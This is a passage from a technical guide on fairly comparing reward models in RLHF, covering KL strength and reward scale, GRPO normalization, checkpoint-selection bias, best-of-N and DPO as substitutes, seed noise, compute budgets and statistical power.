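A reversal like this happens only if one reward model has the higher $a$ and the other has the lower $b$. In their PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, so only $b$ differed. The curves then keep the same order at every $d$ above 1, and further training widens the gaps between them.

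Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that the ranking of reward-model edits can reverse during training. They made eight edited versions of one reward model, each scoring features such as headers, lists and closing summaries higher or lower, and trained six policies with each version. For every edit, they forecast the change in the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed under both GRPO and RLOO. Exploratory analyses linked the reversal to the extra distance the policies had moved. Real upgrades of the reward model, by contrast, kept their order up to step 200.

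### Reward scale and KL strength

When β is above zero, the objective that the optimizer tries to maximize has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for one prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Reward and KL strength enter the solution only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying $r$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

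Suppose a policy answers a prompt well 20% of the time and weakly 80% of the time. The reward model scores good answers 0.1 higher than weak ones, and β is 0.05. The formula multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises their share from 20% to 65%. Doubling the reward model's scores raises the factor to $e^4$, or about 55, and the share of good answers to 93%. Halving β to 0.025 instead gives the same policy. The KL distance is 0.47 nats with the original scores and 1.27 nats with the doubled ones. Comparing reward models at the same β can therefore mislead, as in the earlier example of two reward models with identical rankings.

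To avoid this, a developer can put the reward models on a common scale before choosing β, dividing each model's scores by their typical spread among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts don't matter here, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes $Z(x)$ but not the optimal policy. Suppose a reward model gives easy prompts scores near 5 and hard prompts scores near −5, but varies by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Dividing by the overall standard deviation, about 5, would leave almost no signal to offset the KL penalty.

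Doubling the scores is exactly equivalent to halving β only at the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. When Wang and colleagues varied β and training time together, the policy's initial response to an edited reward model did not depend on β. The response later levelled off at about half the level that β implied. After one edit, the results fitted a hidden penalty of about 0.0065 on top of β, although a follow-up test gave an estimate of 0.0029. With β at 0.005 and a hidden penalty of 0.0065, doubling the scores would double the ratio of reward to total penalty, while halving β would raise it by only 28%. If the hidden penalty stays constant, rescaling the scores is a safer way to correct a difference in scale than changing β.

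The scale of the reward matters less without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero in most of their PPO runs. They expected rescaling the reward to have little effect on those runs because Adam, the algorithm that updates the network's weights, adapts its steps to the size of the gradient.

### What GRPO's normalization removes

In symbols, the credit that GRPO gives to response $i$ is

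$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore makes no difference. Raychev and colleagues found an example in their own code. When they trained reasoning judges with GRPO, a bonus for consistent verdicts doubled the reward of every correct verdict in certain groups, and the normalization cancelled it almost exactly.

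If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, equal β is a fairer setting under GRPO than under PPO. But GRPO's normalization doesn't change the relative spacing of the scores within a group. Scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92 produce the same credits as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which are −0.58 for the first three responses and 1.73 for the fourth. GRPO therefore treats a trivial difference like a decisive one, and if the 0.02 is noise, the policy trains on noise. Conversely, a single terrible response can leave little difference in credit among the others. Scores of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 produce credits of −1.72, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.74, so the best response gets only a little more credit than the two below it.

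Dividing by $s$ is also equivalent, apart from step size, to using the raw scores with a KL strength of $\beta s$ for that prompt. The effective penalty is weak where the reward model gives the responses nearly equal scores, and it weakens further as the scores of the policy's responses become more similar. The same nominal $\beta$ can therefore constrain the policy to different degrees under two reward models.

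Some recipes don't even protect against differences in scale. If the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, dividing by $s$ leaves the ratio of reward to penalty unchanged, so that ratio still depends on the reward's scale. Dr. GRPO and RLOO do not divide by $s$ at all.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Developers can compare reward models by several rules, and each gives an advantage to a certain kind of reward model.

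| What the comparison holds equal | What it favors |
|---|---|
| KL strength β | A wide spread of scores while more optimization still helps, and a narrow spread once it does harm |
| KL distance | Quick early gains if the distance is small, and few exploitable errors if it is large |
| Training steps | Fast training in short runs, and resistance to overoptimization in long ones |
| Tuning effort, with separate settings for each reward model | A high peak, even a brief one |
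| Nothing, with whole curves of quality against KL | Neither, but the curves may cross and leave no overall winner |

**Equal β** works well for comparing optimizers on a single reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that the reward minus the KL penalty then measures how close each optimizer came to the optimal policy. Penalized rewards are not comparable across two reward models, because the models have different optimal policies and different values of $Z(x)$.

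The choice of β can also matter more than the choice of reward model. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies by online DPO with one answer-only judge and five values of β. The peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. In their main comparison, run at β = 0.02, the largest gap in peak rating between answer-only and reasoning judges was 302 points. The best β was the smallest they tried, so the optimum may be lower. They did not repeat the sweep with a reasoning judge, so it is unknown whether the answer-only judges would keep their lead at β = 0.002.

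Comparing policies at equal KL distance removes the effect of scale, because multiplying a reward model's scores only moves the optimal policy along the same curve. The developer still has to choose a distance that suits the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the best possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the KL distance allowed. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8. Ignoring constants, the reward model with more data has a 22% higher ceiling at 14 nats, but both have the same ceiling at 5 nats, so a comparison at 5 nats would hide the benefit of the extra data. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true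 standard. Those experiments covered only best-of-N and policy tilting, which reweights the starting policy's responses, and did not include reinforcement learning.

KL distance can also grow for reasons unrelated to quality. The distance for a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so a policy that moves by 0.02 nats per token accumulates 4 nats over 200 tokens and 8 nats over 400. A policy trained with a reward model that favors long answers therefore reaches a given KL limit sooner. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, two of the eight edited reward models pushed 48% and 30% of responses to the length limit. Reporting KL per token as well as per response reveals such cases.

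Comparing policies at **equal steps** is the easiest rule to follow, but in short runs it favors policies that improve quickly, including when that speed comes from high reward variance. In longer runs, one policy may be near its peak at the chosen step while another is long past its own. With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues saw a 4-billion-parameter policy peak at about step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. The ranking can also change between neighboring checkpoints. The policy trained with the fine-tuned reasoning judge led the off-the-shelf judge's policy by 577 points to 414 at step 450 but trailed it at step 460.

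**Separate tuning** comes closest to how a developer would use a reward model in practice. It is fair only if every reward model gets the same number of trials over the same range of settings. A training recipe that a team has refined around its old reward model favors that model. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* when they compared a new optimizer with PPO, because both used default settings that had been tuned for PPO.

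**Whole curves** show where one reward model overtakes another. The vertical axis must show quality measured by an independent evaluator, because scores from different reward models don't mean the same thing. Brown and colleagues varied the KL strength and plotted the training reward model's score against KL distance for both optimizers. The two optimizers' curves were noisy and nearly identical, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the new optimizer's answers at every KL strength. It saw only 32 prompts per setting and dataset, so the size of the preference is uncertain, but equal reward at equal KL did not guarantee equal ratings.

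A curve does not always require a separate run for every β. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made gold reward level off sooner, but at any KL distance, gold reward was the same with or without it. If that holds, the checkpoints of one long run give the whole curve. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings, so a developer should check it with at least one other β.

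Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, offer a way to estimate the curve before any training. If $r$ is the reward model and $r'$ the measure of quality, the gain in $r'$ at the optimal policy is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left(r'(x,y),\; \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

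A developer can sample responses from the starting policy, score them with $r$ and $r'$, and calculate this for many values of β. With 1,000 responses per prompt, for example, the estimate cannot describe a policy more than $\log 1000$ (about 6.9) nats from the starting policy. The estimate also assumes a perfect optimizer. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit, but PPO and GRPO achieved much less reward at the same KL distance.

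If a team can test only one operating point, it should put the scores on a common scale, fix the KL distance at the level it expects to use in production, and record that choice before seeing any results.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Many papers report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by the same judge that supplies the final score. This inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

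The inflation also biases comparisons between two reward models, because the run whose scores vary more gains more from it. Suppose each run has ten equally good checkpoints, but the scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points in run A and 1 point in run B. Taking the best checkpoint adds about 4.6 points to A and 1.5 to B, so A appears to lead by 3 points. In practice, neighboring checkpoints usually resemble each other, which makes this bias smaller but does not remove it.

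Selecting each run's checkpoint by an evaluator's ratings introduces a second bias, because it favors the evaluator's own preferences, including any that readers don't share. Raychev and colleagues had their main evaluator rate about 47 checkpoints per run and compared the runs by their highest ratings. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's highest-rated checkpoint shared the same opening line.

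Their check with a larger Qwen3 model used stories from these selected snapshots. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only lead of 135 Elo points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons, but the larger model preferred the answer-only stories in only 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the lead of 269 points corresponds to about 82%, and the larger model preferred the answer-only stories in 25 of 40. The 95% intervals for the larger model's preference rates reach only 58% and 76%, below the win rates expected from the Elo ratings.

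Reporting only peaks also hides instability. Policies trained with answer-only judges lost an average of 60 points between their peak and final snapshots, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. Comparing final snapshots would therefore have widened the average gap by about 70 points.

The same bias arises when researchers select settings instead of checkpoints. Ono and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters by the same win rate they later reported. In their summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the cautious optimizer won 60.0% of comparisons and Dr. GRPO won 21.0%, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 5.4 over three seeds. Selection is unlikely to explain a difference that large. They also checked a different stopping rule, and the cautious optimizer's final gold reward exceeded even Dr. GRPO's peak, which came at around 100 nats. Gaps of two or three points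 between methods elsewhere in the same comparison are less reliable.

A developer can avoid reporting a score inflated by lucky selection by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another. Choosing it with a different judge also reduces the influence of the final judge's biases. Alternatively, the developer can fix a stopping rule in advance, such as taking the last checkpoint below a certain KL distance. Reporting the final checkpoint's score next to the selected one's shows how much the result depends on when training stops.

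### How the optimizer changes what accuracy predicts

The choice of optimizer also affects studies that test whether benchmark accuracy predicts downstream quality. Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 112,000 preference examples, varying only the share of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 ordered pairs.

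They used the same Llama model as the starting policy and optimized it against every reward model, once by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and once by PPO with the KL penalty set to zero. Their measure of success was the normalised drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

$J_{r^*}$ is the average score under the reward model that serves as the true standard, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized with the true standard. If optimizing with the true standard raises the score from 2 to 6 and optimizing with the substitute raises it to 5, the ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means the substitute made the policy worse.

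The earlier correlations, 0.753 under best-of-N and 0.610 under PPO, are Spearman correlations between accuracy and this ratio on the 2,733 distinct prompts of RewardBench. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Best-of-N results tracked how well a reward model separated middling responses from poor ones, while PPO results tracked how well it separated the best responses from middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy into the range of high-scoring responses.

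The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method, so they are not independent observations. Each policy appears in 18 of the pairs, nine times as the one optimized with the substitute and nine times as the one optimized with the true standard. The 95% interval around 0.61 would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.73 if all 90 pairs were independent, and from about −0.03 to 0.90 if there were only ten independent observations. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two.

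An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the difference between best-of-N and PPO may be partly noise. They repeated the PPO test with the same reward models and several KL strengths:

| KL strength | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

At a KL strength of zero, the correlation was 0.484, although the main experiment gave 0.610 for the same setting. That difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the 0.14 difference between best-of-N and PPO. A moderate penalty seems to make accuracy more predictive of the overall ranking, which Wen and colleagues attribute to more stable training. But the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the most accurate reward model always trains the best policy, fell as the penalty grew, so accuracy became less reliable for picking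 the single best reward model.

The ten reward models differ only in label noise, so the study provides little evidence about reward models with different preferences. In a further best-of-N test, the correlation was clearly lower among reward models trained on different parts of the data than among those of different sizes trained on the same data.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmark designs that predict overoptimization. They recommend pairing better and worse responses that differ in correctness but as little as possible otherwise, making many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and using responses from a variety of models. They also found that designs correlating extremely highly with overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. A reward model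 can resist overoptimization without being useful. For example, one that gives every response the same score cannot be overoptimized, but it cannot improve a policy either.

### Best-of-N and DPO as substitutes

Best-of-N is attractive for validation because it needs no training run or tuning, but it applies very little optimization. Its KL distance, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, is about 1.84 nats for N = 16, 6.2 nats for the N of 1,280 that Wen and colleagues used, and 10 nats for N = 60,000. (Wen and colleagues take the logarithm to base 2, which makes their reported distances larger.) In the worked example, reward model B catches up with A at 16 nats, which would require an N of about 24 million, so a best-of-16 test would always choose A.

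Best-of-N also can't make a response more than N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If that policy writes a response with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among N samples, and so the chance that it is selected, is at most $Np$. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses can reach at most 0.16% under best-of-16, however highly the reward model scores it. PPO and GRPO can increase the exploit's probability at every update until it dominates. Because each update starts from the previous update's policy, training can also reach responses that the starting policy would practically never write.

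For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization between methods. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against the training reward model's score, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak. Best-of-N can thus screen out reward models that choose badly even among ordinary responses, but a good best-of-N result is little evidence of how a reward model will hold up under long training. The PPO results in *RewardBench 2* also suggest this limitation.

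Offline DPO has a related limitation, because the reward model never scores the new responses that the policy learns to write. Overoptimization can still occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. These methods can train directly on preference data without a reward model, so a decline in win rate may reflect faults in the data or the training method.

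Online DPO is a closer substitute for PPO because the reward model keeps judging fresh responses. But it ignores the size of the scores, so it cannot show whether a reward model is badly scaled for PPO. How the pairs are filtered also matters. Raychev and colleagues had each judge compare every pair of stories in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. A judge's sensitivity to order therefore affected both which pairs the policy trained on and how accurate their labels were.

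Raychev and colleagues' finding that larger judges train better policies also rests on online DPO alone. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,488 against 1,437. Each figure comes from a single run. A team that plans to train with best-of-N or PPO would need to repeat the comparison with its own optimizer.

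## Budgeting the runs: compute, random seeds and how many reward models to compare

Several of the comparisons described so far use one training run per reward model. Single runs are common because training is expensive, but they don't let a team tell whether a reward model did better because it is better or because its run had a lucky seed.

### What one run costs

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They used four machines for the policy and four more to host a judge that reasons before it scores. Each machine had eight A100 GPUs, and a run took about 120 hours, so it cost

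$$(4 + 4) \times 8 \times 120 = 7{,}680 \text{ A100-hours}$$

Half of that went to running the judge. Training it took much less, at 80 A100-hours for each pass of supervised fine-tuning and 640 to 1,280 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

Training with a judge that compares responses in pairs took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, or about 46,000 A100-hours for a run of the same length. GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt, so a judge that scores them one at a time makes eight judgments per prompt, while one that compares every pair makes 28, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders.

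Runs can use much less compute. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, completed about 240 runs in about 235 H100-hours by using policies of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and math problems with checkable answers. But results from small policies may not hold for larger ones. SimPO, a variant of DPO, was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li compared training algorithms, so it is unknown whether rankings of reward models change as much with policy size.

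Shortening the runs is risky too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the evaluating judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster, so a run half as long would have missed the main effect. Even best-of-N, the usual low-compute screen, can require a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues needed to sample and score about 35 million responses for their best-of-N evaluation.

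### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that link benchmark scores to human ratings of trained policies. Their benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), contains 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It also contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses.

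To find out which scores predict the results of training, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. They used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two academic test sets. The untrained model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored all of them. For DPO, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model.

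The nine policies then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three models without this training. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
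| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

Four of the nine policies, including the one trained with the largest reward model, ended no better than the model they started from. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons between them.

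Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted these scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

The predictor's labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the 0.77 describes how well Arena votes predict later Arena votes, for one starting policy and offline DPO. Accuracy on the same pairs might predict other users' ratings less well. Four authors had also worked on Athene, whose reward models took the top two places, although blind voting prevented users from knowingly favoring them.

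### How little nine reward models can show

The standard way to calculate an interval for a correlation $r$ is to transform it:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where $n$ is the number of reward models, not of votes. With $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. Converting the ends of the interval back gives a range from about 0.22 to 0.95. The benchmark could be a nearly perfect guide to training results or a poor one.

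A single reward model can also determine much of the result. Average accuracy on PPE's checkable prompts has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, calculated from the published figures. Removing Athene-RM-70B, which leads on both measures, lowers the correlation to about 0.33.

To distinguish a true correlation of 0.77 from 0.5 with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs

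$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_{0.77} - z_{0.5}}\right)^2 + 3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{1.020 - 0.549}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 39$$

reward models. At 7,680 A100-hours per run, one run for each would take about 300,000 A100-hours.

Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another can be even harder, because good benchmarks tend to rank reward models alike. Malik and colleagues compared five benchmarks on the 17 reward models from their PPO experiments, and every pair correlated at 0.89 or higher. They had trained 120 reward models, so the number of PPO runs limited the test.

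### Trying many metrics

Frick and colleagues calculated correlations for 74 combinations, 25 of metric and test set on the checkable prompts and 49 of metric and prompt category on the human votes. Luck inflates the highest of so many correlations. If a team tests ten unrelated and worthless metrics on nine reward models, the best one typically reaches a correlation of about 0.54. With 74 such metrics, the best one typically reaches about 0.75.

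The 74 in PPE overlap heavily, so chance would produce a lower maximum than that. Accuracy on human votes is also a natural metric to choose in advance, which makes the 0.77 more credible than the same figure for an obscure metric. The paper's highest figure, 0.80, deserves more caution because it appeared when the authors varied how they combined accuracy across prompt categories and gave more weight to each reward model's weakest ones. They explain that training exploits any weak area, which is plausible, but testing this requires a new set of reward models. A team can avoid the problem by naming one metric before training, or by choosing the metric on some reward models and reporting its correlation on others.

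### The range of reward models

The choice of reward models can also make a benchmark look worse or better than it is. Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent models that scored well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. That makes the test relevant to developers, but it leaves little variation in the RewardBench scores. If the relationship is linear and the noise is the same everywhere, narrowing the range changes a correlation $\rho$ to

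$$\rho' = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of benchmark scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all reward models. If the selected models' scores spread half as widely, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55. With only nine models, chance could then turn a weak positive correlation negative. The negative result for RewardBench is therefore evidence that it cannot rank the best reward models reliably, but not that higher scores are harmful.

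The opposite happens when a study includes very bad reward models. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, benchmark score correlated with the outcome at 0.88 among the 12 reward models that matched the policy, but that figure depends on three very poor models. Among the other nine, the correlation was −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49. A developer choosing between two good reward models needs to know the correlation among good ones, and nine models are too few to estimate it.

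### Noise that more votes cannot reduce

Three kinds of randomness affect the final score of a policy:

- Evaluation noise comes from which prompts the test contains, which answers the policy happens to sample and how the voters or judge happen to decide.
- Training-seed noise comes from repeating the policy's training with the same reward model. The seed controls the order of the prompts and, in reinforcement learning, the responses that the policy samples.
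- Reward-model-seed noise comes from training the reward model again on the same data with the same settings.

More prompts or votes reduce only evaluation noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes the general point that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds. Evaluation noise can still be large on a small test. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that, over four rounds of evaluation, one trained model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest but only 0.6 points on the much larger MATH benchmark. Neither figure includes variation between training runs.

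The intervals in the Chatbot Arena table cover only evaluation noise, because Frick and colleagues trained one policy with each reward model. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 31 points higher than the one trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward, with a margin of error of about 13 points from the votes. If retraining a policy typically moved its score by 10 points, the margin would grow to about 31 points, as large as the gap, and more votes could not bring it below 28.

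Retraining the reward model adds variation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B with the same data and settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. This disagreement affects training only when it changes the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

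The PPO results of Malik and colleagues suggest that it can matter. Two of their Llama-based reward models have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, but the policies trained with them scored 54.5 and 55.8. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the 1.2 points between the best and worst of the nine good matched reward models. The difference may come from the reward models, the PPO runs or the selection of checkpoints.

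To show that one released reward model is better than another, a team only needs to repeat the policy training, not retrain the reward models. If the claim is that a new dataset or training method produces better reward models, the team must train several reward models with each dataset or method.

If a team trains $m$ reward models by the same method, trains $k$ policies with each and tests every policy on $n$ fresh prompts, the variance of the average score is

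$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{mk} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{mkn}$$

Suppose that the choice of reward-model seed and the choice of training seed each add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that each prompt is scored as a win or a loss, with a standard deviation of about 50 points.

| Reward models | Policies per reward model | Prompts per policy | Standard error (points) |
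|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2,500 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.9 |

The last three designs use 10,000 test answers each. With one reward model and one policy, the error can never fall below 1.4 points.

### How much scores vary between seeds

In recent studies of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the standard deviation between seeds is often between 0.2 and 1 point. *QLPO* (2026) compared two training methods on two models, with three seeds each. The methods differed in accuracy by 0.3 and 0.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7, so the experiment could not separate them on accuracy, but it did on response length, which fell by 27% and 49%. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds for each of two reinforcement learning methods, slightly more than for supervised fine-tuning. In *The Art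 of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), three large runs gave a margin of error of about 2 points for the level at which performance would plateau.

The amount of noise also depends on the policy and the optimizer, so a team cannot assume that another paper's figure applies to its own runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter coding model and at most about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. In *PRIOR* (2026), the same GRPO recipe gave a standard deviation of 0.19 points from one starting checkpoint and 1.08 from another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

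Some training runs fail outright. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, but the third scored 68.7 and left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between datasets and recipes that they had been trying to explain, and about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so such failures are not limited to reinforcement learning.

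Three seeds also give a very rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points, but if the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.3 to 28 points.

There is less evidence on open-ended tasks with reward models, but the noise may be greater there. In the summarization test by Ono and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds reached 5.4 points. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies by PPO on the average score of their ten reward models, and 29% of the policies scored below the starting policy. A team that trained only one policy could easily have concluded that the reward model did harm. GPT-2 is small and old, and part of the spread is evaluation noise, so the percentage may differ for current policies.

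Repeated runs are useful only if changing the seed changes the run. Li found that a bug in passing the seed to PyTorch's data sampler had made all supervised and DPO runs identical across seeds. The resulting standard deviations of zero looked like perfect stability. After Li fixed the bug, the standard deviation reached 2.0 points for DPO at 3 billion parameters. Repeating only the last stage of a pipeline also understates the noise, as *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own seed test.

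### Dividing the budget

The number of runs needed to compare two reward models depends on the gap $\Delta$ between them and the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. For 80% power, each reward model needs about

$$k = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, a gap of 2 points takes 4 runs per reward model and a gap of 1 point takes 16. At 7,680 A100-hours per run, the 32 runs for a 1-point gap would cost about 246,000 A100-hours. The gap of 0.24 points that Yang and colleagues found between two rubric methods would take more than 270 runs per method. Using the same formula with 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one. They could afford neither.

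With three runs per reward model, the observed gap must exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. *Probe with Participation Trophies* pairs runs by seed and tests how often randomly flipping the sign of each difference would produce a total at least as large as the real one. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the difference would not be significant at the 0.05 level even if one side won on every seed.

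Testing many candidates against one baseline requires a stricter threshold. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five seeds for each. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 independent tests of variants with no real effect would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, and no variant was significantly better than the original. The best one led by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant if it had been the only variant tested.

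*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that using one seed is defensible when the variation within the run shows that other seeds could change the result very little, but not when the result is a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning.

Testing whether a benchmark predicts training results calls for a different division of the budget. Suppose that the true effects of reward models have a standard deviation of 2 points, seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the benchmark correlates with the true effects at 0.8. A team with 36 runs could train once with each of 36 reward models or three times with each of 12. Seed noise would lower the expected correlation to about 0.72 with single runs and 0.77 with three runs each. But the 95% interval would be 0.51 to 0.85 around the 0.72, compared with 0.35 to 0.93 around the 0.77. More reward models are therefore a better use of the runs than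 more repeats. The team should still repeat training for a few reward models so that it can estimate the seed noise and correct the correlation for it.

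## Choosing the judge that scores the trained policies, and tracing what it shares with the reward model

More training runs and test prompts reduce random error but do not remove any bias in the judge. Most teams score their trained policies on one of a few public benchmarks, each pairing a set of prompts with an LLM judge. What you can infer about a reward model from the score depends on how the benchmark calculates the score from the judge's verdicts and on what the judge has in common with the reward model.

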